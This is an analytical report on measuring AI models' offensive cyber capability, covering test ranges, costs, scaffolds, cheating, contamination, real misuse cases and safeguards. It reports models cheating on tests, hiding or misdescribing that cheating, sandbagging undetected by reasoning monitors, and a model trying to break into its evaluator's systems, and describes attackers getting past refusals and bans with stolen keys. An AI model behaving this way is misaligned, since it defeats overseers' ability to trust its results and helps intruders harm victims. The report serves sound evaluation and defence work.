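Within weeks, AISI had results from a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The difference between three and six could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. An attacker with access only to the earlier version might have spent heavily on extra attempts without getting the same result.

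The newer Mythos Preview also seems to have reached the point where longer runs stop helping. McFadyen and colleagues found that its average progress on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of all 32 steps. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off too, probably because it could not do the later steps at all. Another attempt is worth the spending with the newer Mythos Preview, which has a good chance of success, but not with Sonnet 4.5, which would probably fail in the same places.

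In both ranges, the agent starts with network access and nobody tries to stop it, so AISI limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks.

### Zero Energy

AISI then worked with the security company SpecterOps for five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, whose designers planted a route for the attacker to find, Zero Energy has no planted route, and its security controls are stronger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

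The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and from the fuller figures that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
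| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%. Repeated attempts, which mattered a lot for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, are therefore almost unnecessary here. When a model always succeeds, the cost per success is the cost of one run. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little harder to interpret because it excludes unfinished runs.

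Both models cost about $10 or $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of $168 is a better estimate of what an attacker would pay. An attacker who started 12 runs together and stopped them all at the first success would still finish in about five hours, at a cost of roughly $600 if the other runs cost about as much per hour. On a real network, 12 simultaneous intrusions would probably be much easier to notice than one.

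According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. In earlier systems such as Incalmo, the scaffold's designers supplied working tools, but the Astra models used some of their token budget to make their own. A larger budget can therefore replace some of the work of designing a scaffold, if the model is good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, failed every time, so it apparently was not good enough.

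The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI warns that the results do not reflect what happens with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. GPT-6.2 Astra was also a pre-release version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters especially for the cost figures. An agent that takes 15 hours and can make any number of mistakes has a much easier job than one that defenders can throw out after the first suspicious command. An interrupted run still costs money, and the next one may face a network that is on alert.

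The error makes it harder to say how the models would have done from the intended starting point. Zero Energy still differs from The Last Ones, though, because the models had to find a route that the designers had not built into the hardened network.

The price of a given result is also falling. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford abilities that were once too expensive for most. Better models also lower the price if they need fewer tokens or attempts. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test outside the ranges, in which the security company had seven generally available models search for a critical zero-day in V8. An earlier model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for about $4. Xint sells security testing and reports on a single flaw, so the size of the drop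 may not be typical. Finding a flaw also costs less than building a working attack with it. But the example shows that a cost estimate can quickly go out of date, even when the attacker's skill and the target stay the same.

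## What a score does and does not show

Tools, scaffolds and budgets all affect how well a model does, and which of them a tester should hold fixed depends on the question. To compare two models' hacking ability, the tester should give both the same setup, so that any difference in their scores comes from the models. If the question is how much one model can do, the tester should keep changing the setup until no change improves the result.

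One setup is rarely suitable both for comparing models and for measuring the most each can do. If a tester spends a month on the scaffold for one model and a day on the scaffold for another, their scores partly measure the tester's effort. But if the setup stays the same for years, it will limit what the best models can do on the test.

### AISI's time horizons

AISI uses a fixed setup to track progress. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete at a chosen success rate. The tasks are self-contained hacking exercises. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, meaning the model would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert that long.

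AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that these limits understate what models can do, but keeps them so that results are comparable over time. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. Without the token cap, recent models succeed too often to reach that point within the test, so AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

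AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But newer models gain more from large budgets, so the budget cap probably lowers their measured performance more than that of older models, and best performance may have grown faster than the measured trend.

Time horizons measured in different setups are not comparable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study in which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given 2 million tokens, could do tasks that take experts about three hours. That is 11 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, but Lyptus measured horizons at a 50% success rate on its own tests, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much better the newer models are.

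Identical conditions can also suit some models better than others. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, nine models worked on 71 CTF tasks in the same ReAct scaffold. Some used a tool in nearly every message, as intended, but three did so in fewer than 75%. Each time a model replied without using a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context. AISI thinks different prompts might have helped those models.

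Adapting the setup to each model avoids this problem, but a tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may produce prompts that work only on the tasks used for the adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends using about 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and reporting results only on the rest.

### Why scaffolding has no single effect

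An example with invented scores shows why "how much does scaffolding add?" has no general answer. Two models take the same test, once in a plain harness and once in an engineered scaffold:

| Invented scores | Plain harness | Engineered scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Model B | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Gain from using B instead of A | 25 points | 5 points | |

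The scaffold adds 30 points to model A's score and 10 to model B's. The average gain is 20 points, which is wrong for both models. B leads A by 25 points in the plain harness but by only 5 in the engineered scaffold, so whether a tester judges B much more capable than A or nearly equal to it depends on which setup they use.

Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and its size here is the difference between the two gains:

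$$(50-20)-(55-45)=20 \text{ points}$$

If the interaction were zero, the scaffold would add the same amount to both models' scores, and a single figure would describe its effect. The interaction remains when success is measured in odds instead of percentage points, since the scaffold multiplies A's odds of success by 4 and B's by about 1.5.

An interaction also means that the credit for a result can be divided in more than one way. Model B in the engineered scaffold scores 35 points more than model A in the plain harness. If we add the scaffold first, it accounts for 30 points, or 86% of the gain. If we change the model first, the scaffold accounts for only 10 points, or 29%. Both calculations are correct, so whether the scaffold accounts for most of the gain can depend entirely on which change we make first.

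The 30 points also apply only to these tasks and this budget. Model B might gain little because the remaining tasks are much harder, or because the engineers designed the scaffold around A's weaknesses. A different scaffold could help B more.

### Errors that make a score too low

AISI collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models, and many of the failures had nothing to do with hacking skill. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually did so through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring counted these refusals as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

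When refusals lower a model's score, a new run with the safeguards off is much better evidence of its capability than a score recalculated without the refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 35% of all attempts. Leaving out the refusals raises its score to 50%. But the model may refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and these may also be the hardest, so 50% may be too high. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains how to build an automatic scanner that finds refusals, using Cybench runs as its example.

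Some models in AISI's study gave up less openly. They stopped using tools, declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high".

Models sometimes end a run soon after it starts. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) had to discard one set of 23 runs in *Every Model Cheats* because Grok 4.20 ended 18 of them within six messages. The company hosting a model can also affect scores by running a compressed version or allowing less context than the developer does. The International Network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores to catch this. Too small a token budget also lowers scores, as AISI's long runs showed.

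A model could also fail on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected by monitors that read its written reasoning. This doesn't mean that Astra held back in its cyber tests, and its high scores make that unlikely for most of them. But if a model with this ability scored low, written reasoning that showed no sign of sandbagging would not rule it out.

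### Cheating

Agents can also get the answer without carrying out the attack the test is supposed to measure. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode studied how often 22 models from seven companies did this on 23 Cybench challenges. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions to many such challenges.

Each model tried every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. One set had no rule against cheating. The "standard" set prohibited looking up the solution or taking the flag from the test's own files. The "severe" set listed forbidden actions and included a threat of automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every run, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

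| Instructions | Passed | Solved without cheating | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

With no rule against it, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no challenges in that condition. Cheating hid differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 challenges, but GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them without cheating and Opus 4.8 only eight.

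The 41.5% overstates what the models could do unaided, but the 26.1% probably understates it, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to find it by itself. Under the standard rule, Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges without cheating, 12 more than before. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four challenges, so it probably doesn't explain an increase of 12. To measure a model's unaided ability, the tester therefore has to prevent cheating and run the test again, rather than subtract the cheated passes from the score.

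"Cheating" is a harsh word for the runs with no rule against looking up solutions, since the researchers had supplied a search tool. They also counted a pass as cheated if the agent had tried to cheat, even if the attempt might not have helped. These choices partly explain why their figures are much higher than earlier ones. With no rule, 15% of all runs were cheated passes. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs.

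Instructions reduced cheating, but eight models still had cheated passes under the severe rule. The number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 with no rule to 25 under the severe rule, while the number in which agents looked for the answer inside the test environment rose from 15 to 20. A tester who wants to exclude cheating has to cut off access to the answers.

Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Asking the models afterwards was a poor way to detect this, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. These results count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

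AISI once accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert. Unlike looking up a flag, breaking out of a test environment takes hacking skill, as OpenAI's models demonstrated when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. An evaluator should exclude such a run from the score but still report it as evidence of what the model can do.

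Faulty tasks and graders also cause many false successes. Milner and colleagues traced how agents had recovered 1,056 flags in four CTF benchmarks. The agent had carried out an attack in 72.9% of cases and had worked out the flag by valid reasoning in another 10.9%. The other 16.2% lacked adequate support. In 151 of those cases the flag was exposed, and in 17 the agent remembered or looked up the answer. Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking.

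Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of the logs from one of CAISI's internal benchmarks, agents had passed by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of using the intended flaw.

### Remembered flaws

A model may also have seen a task's answer in its training data, a problem known as *contamination*. Milner and colleagues cite a study, *CTFusion*, in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of CTF challenges and 6.3% in live competitions. Contamination could explain the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

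OpenAI gives a clearer example in its warning about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different published flaw that also affected the target, used it to run its own code, and received credit for the task.

Memory of published flaws may have helped Astra reach a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it doesn't explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Remembering such flaws is useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fixes, but it is poor evidence that a model can exploit an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra still ran its own code far more often than Sol, with far fewer tokens. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test based on privately written programs,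 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%.

### When a failure counts

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task in at least one setup, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because there are always other setups that the tester didn't try.

The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model has it, the test brings it out 60% of the time. If the model lacks it, there is still a 5% chance of a false pass, through cheating or a fault in the grader. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

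$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.95}\approx 30\%$$

After a pass, the chance is 92%. The pass therefore almost removes the tester's doubt, while the failure leaves plenty.

How much a pass or a failure shows depends on the quality of the test. If better elicitation brings out the ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability to 5%, which is strong evidence that it doesn't. But if cheating is so easy that 40% of models without the ability pass the original test, a pass raises that chance only to 60%.

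A failure can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability if the tester has good reason to think the test would have brought that ability out. METR (2024) describes a suitable procedure. Testers first work on elicitation with a separate set of development tasks. They then run the test tasks with an appropriate token budget and number of attempts, and allow for ability they may have missed. *Declare and Justify* (2024), however, argues that any conclusion that a model is safe rests on several assumptions, including adequate elicitation, and that evaluators cannot currently justify many of them well.

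Transcripts can show whether the model made a serious effort and whether its tools worked. A failure is also more informative if another model has succeeded in the same environment, because the task is then known to be solvable. For example, both Astra models got through the Zero Energy range, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there is good evidence that Sol is weaker than they are, but less good evidence that no scaffold could get Sol through.

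The number of trials also limits what a failure can show. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, but this doesn't rule out a success rate of around one in three, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a score only if the report describes how the tester got it. The following details matter most:

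| Detail | What the report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and who hosted it | Two versions of Mythos Preview got different results on the same ranges |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off | Refusals can look like a lack of skill |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, and any changes | The same model can score very differently in another one |
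| Tools and access | Software, internet access, source code and any login supplied | The agent may lack something essential or be able to look up the answer |
| Budget | The limit on tokens, turns, time or money, and whether scores were still rising there | A low limit can hide ability |
| Attempts | The number per task and how the score combines them | One success in ten attempts is different from a success on the only attempt |
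| Human help | Every hint, correction and choice of target | Some of the skill may be the tester's |
| Trace checks | Who or what read the transcripts, and how the scoring treated cheating, refusals and faults | The score alone doesn't reveal any of these |

Government guidance now covers much of this list. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the host, the safeguards and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. CAISI published draft practices in January 2026, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and encourages evaluators to explain how they reviewed their transcripts.

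Trace checks have been the weakest part of published reports. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail result alone can hide dangerous actions, shortcuts and faults in the test. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the seven companies whose models they had tested, and found that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) had evaluated cyber capabilities but had not reported checking those results for cheating.

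OpenAI's later report on Astra is better in this respect. On ExploitGym, OpenAI kept the environment offline and counted only successes that the benchmark's judge confirmed as intended. Outsiders still have to trust that check unless they can see the transcripts. Publishing the transcripts in full would be risky because the record of a successful attack can help someone repeat it. A private review by an independent evaluator is probably safer.

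## Why needing less infrastructure lowers the threshold for misuse

The number of people who could use a model's hacking ability to do harm depends on what else an attack requires. An attacker needs hacking expertise, the engineering skill to build any software the model lacks, money for compute, access to a capable model, and a target within reach.

Orchestration used to add to the first two requirements, because someone had to program the scaffold and know enough about hacking to decide what it should do. If a standard harness is enough, more people can attempt an attack, as long as nothing else stops them.

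Something other than the lack of a scaffold might often prevent misuse. For example, a person who can't build a scaffold may also have no way to profit from a break-in, in which case removing the need for a scaffold changes little. The argument is also about attempts, many of which fail.

### Engineering, compute, access and targets

There is good evidence that models need less engineering than they used to. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4 obtained only one file from the simulated Equifax network. Anthropic reports that its successor, Sonnet 4.5, extracted all the personal data from a simulation of the Equifax breach using only a command line and standard open-source tools.

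Attackers now need to do less engineering, both because models have improved and because they can download a scaffold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, notes that public frameworks now reproduce much of the software that one state-backed group built for itself in 2025. Engineering would therefore have become a weaker barrier even if models had stopped improving. A standard harness is still easier to use than a public framework, because a company maintains it and users don't have to find or adapt anything.

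Compute was already cheap for many attacks. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over AISI's hardest range was $168. Some attackers avoid paying at all by stealing *API keys*, the credentials that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

The newest models are harder to get than older ones. For example, Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The threshold for most attackers therefore depends on the best model they can get and how well it works in a harness they can install.

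Attackers can already reach plenty of poorly protected machines on the internet, and automated scanning makes them easy to find. AI does not provide this access. The remaining requirement is expertise, which is the hardest to assess without watching people attempt an attack.

### RAND's trial and retest

RAND has done two studies with the same hacking challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, worked on three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rest worked without AI.

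In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed were not significant either.

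Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills or the motivation to continue, while helping less with the rest of the attack. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

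The trial's results are compatible with chatbots having given novices moderate uplift on the easiest chain. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain and about half had completed it, the two groups would have had to differ by roughly 16 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. A comparison among novices alone would have needed a larger difference. The finding is clearer on the harder chains because almost nobody completed them.

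Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totalled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only minimally, to deal with unresponsive processes. Participants in the trial had eight hours and still almost never solved the harder challenges.

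Three things changed between the studies:

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Leading models of 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | A chatbot that gave advice | Claude Code, which can run commands |
| Who did the hacking | The participant | The agent |

The two studies don't show how much each change contributed. Perhaps Opus 4.1 could already have solved some of the harder challenges in Claude Code, and perhaps novices would still have failed with Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. Testing those two combinations would help separate the effects. But the combined change is what matters for judging misuse, because a novice who installs Claude Code today gets both the newer model and the tools.

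The retest measured what agents could do, but not uplift, meaning how much they would help a novice. A novice would have to install the harness, get the model to cooperate and notice when a run had stalled. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may put some people off, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with it. A novice might also believe a false report of success, which is a bigger problem on a real network than in a CTF, where the hidden string shows whether the attack worked.

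The challenges had no active defenders. One agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on its target, which saved time and money, so the times and costs may be slightly lower than if every run had started on an untouched machine. The incident suggests that a half-repaired system could be easier for the next agent to attack.

Even with these limits, the retest is strong evidence that attacks on known types of weakness in undefended systems now require very little expertise. Prompts containing no hacking knowledge were enough to complete tasks that people with technical backgrounds had failed while using a chatbot.

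Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. This went further because the model was searching for unknown flaws. However, their experience is weaker evidence about the public, because they were professional engineers at the company that made the model and had access to it before its release. Carlini and colleagues present the episode as an example rather than a controlled test, so it gives no success rate.

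### What recorded attacks required

Real attacks show which requirements still matter outside a test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

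The group had built a framework that divided each operation among several instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The group put its engineering effort into connecting these parts, not into inventing new attack techniques, and standard harnesses now do much more of that connecting work.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, and decided what data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. These estimates seem to exclude the work of building the framework.

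A case from 2026 involved much less custom software. The inexperienced hacker who breached at least 14 companies had put Claude Code and Codex on a compromised server, where the server's owner found them. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 recovered sessions. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the strongest models of the time, and had copied Claude Code from a software developer's hacked server instead of installing it.

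Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave only vague instructions. Claude did most of the hacking, including looking for exposed services, identifying possible flaws, writing exploits and collecting data. The attacker was unskilled enough to reveal their probable identity, at one point asking Claude to edit a résumé with their full name on it.

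AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) documents another attacker of limited skill, a Russian-speaking individual or small group. FortiGate devices protect the edge of company networks, and between 11 January and 18 February 2026 the attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write tools, and did not need a flaw in the devices because they had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet.

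| Attacker | Software around the model | Human work | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored group, 2025 | A custom framework that coordinated instances of Claude Code | Choosing targets, approving major steps, checking results | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Hacker with Claude Code and Codex, 2026 | Standard harnesses, one of them stolen | Mostly short, vague instructions | At least 14 companies breached |
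| FortiGate attacker, 2026 | Open-source attack tools and many scripts that AI had written | Running the tools and following AI-written plans | Over 600 devices accessed |
| Political activist, 2026 | A self-built scanner and a framework for managing subagents | Choosing targets and building tools with Claude | At least four websites breached, about 140,000 records taken from another target |

The case with 14 companies matches the threshold argument most closely because it shows that a person with little skill can break into real companies with a public model in a standard harness. We don't know how many companies the attacker tried and failed to breach, so the case provides little evidence about how often such attacks succeed.

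The other two cases from 2026 still involved custom software, but AI helped to write it. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Someone directing this work may still need some technical knowledge, but doesn't need a team of programmers.

Some of Anthropic's cases are better evidence that a few people can now do the work of a large team than that anyone can do it. They fit poorly with Anthropic's broader conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One group that used Claude to look for flaws in security products included two university students in computing, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Another case involved suspected Russian state espionage.

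These cases are not enough to estimate the rate of misuse. Investigators found the logs of the two less skilled attackers because both had left their files where others could get them, and more careful attackers are harder to find. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with Claude.

### More attackers and more capable attackers

An attack that needs less infrastructure can increase harm in two ways. More people may be able to carry out attacks that were already common, or existing attackers may succeed against targets that used to be too hard for them. The number of break-ins depends on both:

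$$\text{break-ins} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{success rate}$$

Suppose 100 skilled attackers make ten attempts each and succeed 5% of the time, breaking into 50 organisations. If cheap agents bring in 1,000 novices who make five attempts each and succeed 1% of the time, the novices add another 50 break-ins. The total doubles even though no skilled attacker has improved, and the average success rate falls from 5% to 1.7%. Novices can therefore do considerable harm even if their success rate is low.

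The FortiGate campaign is an example of greater scale without much greater skill. AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The attacker could not repair an exploit that didn't work, and moved on when a target was well protected. But AI still helped one person or a very small group produce a toolkit that would normally suggest a development team.

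Some evidence suggests, however, that AI agents help skilled users most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day CTF competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may also have differed from the others in other ways.

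Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* also finds that prior skill matters a great deal. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied logs that attackers had left on computers. Novices could build malicious tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them much. Advanced users built automated systems for breaking into networks or finding zero-days. In one set of logs, from an operator with some security experience, the AI built a password-guessing program that made it easy to try about 1.9 million passwords, but none of them worked.

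In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, at least on the easiest chain. The tasks may explain the difference. Help with the first steps is more useful to beginners because experts already know them. On a difficult target, an expert can recognise a promising result and redirect the agent, while a beginner may not know what to ask for. The retest suggests that experts' advantage is shrinking on tasks an agent can complete alone, though it probably remains on harder ones.

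Research on ordinary criminals has found smaller effects. Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) describes a study of cybercrime forum posts, which found that AI had made the most difference to easily automated work such as running social media bots. Even experienced hackers mainly used chatbots for coding questions. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) reports that the same study found coding assistants most useful to people who already had skills.

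This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's report, because the forum study looked at what criminals commonly discussed, while Anthropic selected the most unusual operations it had found. Forum posts are also a poor guide to what an agent can do for people who have just started using one. In a separate analysis of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The analysis included only accounts with enough detail to assess, which may have been more active or advanced than most.

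The evidence that there are more attackers is stronger than the evidence that novices can do everything an expert can. There is also evidence that attackers are more capable, but mostly those who already had skill or an organisation behind them. The two effects call for different defences. Basic precautions would have stopped much of the FortiGate campaign, but an expert with agents that search for zero-days can threaten organisations that already take those precautions.

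### Safeguards and account bans

One objection is that a standard harness usually connects to a model run by a company that can refuse requests or close accounts. A novice may depend on that company more than a state-backed group does, because the novice can't easily set up an alternative.

Safeguards can work well. OpenAI's default filters, for example, stopped GPT-5.5 from acting at all in most ExploitGym tasks. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the malicious cyber operations it investigated. This is encouraging, but limited access to some of those models could be part of the reason, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

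Older models did much worse at blocking misuse in real attacks. In the 14-company case, OALABS counted ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex, and the attacker overcame most of them. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection in the logs it studied, though they sometimes interrupted an operation. One model supplied a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic before resisting further work on it. In another case, a refusal led the attacker to switch to a model without safeguards.

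Stricter refusals would also hinder legitimate security work. Professional testers ask for much of the same work as criminals, and a model often can't verify who has permission to attack a system. OALABS's researchers had requests blocked while they were building the program to analyse the attacker's logs. Help Net Security reports their view that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can move to less restrictive models. That is plausible for simple attacks but less convincing for the hardest ones, where the strongest models have a large advantage and attackers who lost access to them would be less capable.

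Account bans have a similar weakness. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over about ten days, but the group had already broken into some of its targets. Stolen keys make bans even less effective because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. When the provider disables one key, the attacker can switch to another. The political activist had software that rotated among stolen keys.

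Bans are useful even when they come late, because they interrupt an operation and the provider can then warn victims and study what happened. An attacker can avoid them by running an open-weight model on private hardware, but has to provide the compute and accept a weaker model. A better harness can make up for some of that weakness. In *The Offensive Frontier*, Booz Allen found that only one of the 18 models it tested could carry out a complete attack, but warned that harnesses can greatly increase what the others can do. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, an inexpensive harness erased the ranking of the models.

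Safeguards therefore raise the threshold for misuse most when they protect a model that is clearly better than any unrestricted alternative. The model's advantage is temporary if weaker models catch up or better harnesses become public.

### Defended targets and the work after a break-in

No one tried to stop the agent in RAND's challenges or AISI's ranges. Real defenders can block an address, reset a password or disconnect a machine, and an unskilled attacker may not know how to respond. The FortiGate attacker repeatedly failed against patched systems, which supports this objection.

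But that attacker could choose easier targets, and hundreds were available. Strong defences protect the organisations that have them and may push attackers toward those that don't. A novice with no particular victim in mind doesn't need to defeat a good security team, unlike someone who wants data from one well-protected company.

Tests on defended networks are still rare. Booz Allen ran one and used the network's logs, rather than the models' own claims, to score the models. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos, when given a stolen employee login, gained administrator control on every attempt. This is evidence that defences alone won't always stop the strongest model once an attacker has a way in. But getting the login is a separate task, and the result doesn't show how a novice would fare with a weaker public model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear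 all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building evaluations with active defences, which should make this objection easier to assess.

Skilled attackers are also using agents to evade defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rebuilt it if it was detectable. Attackers used to have to work to replace a tool each time defenders learned to recognise it. If they can replace it automatically, they have less work to do.

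Breaking in is also only part of most crimes. A criminal has to find something valuable, sell it or persuade the victim to pay, and keep the money without being caught. In the 14-company case, Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, and the attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit from it. But most of the policy blocks came at this stage, and the logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money.

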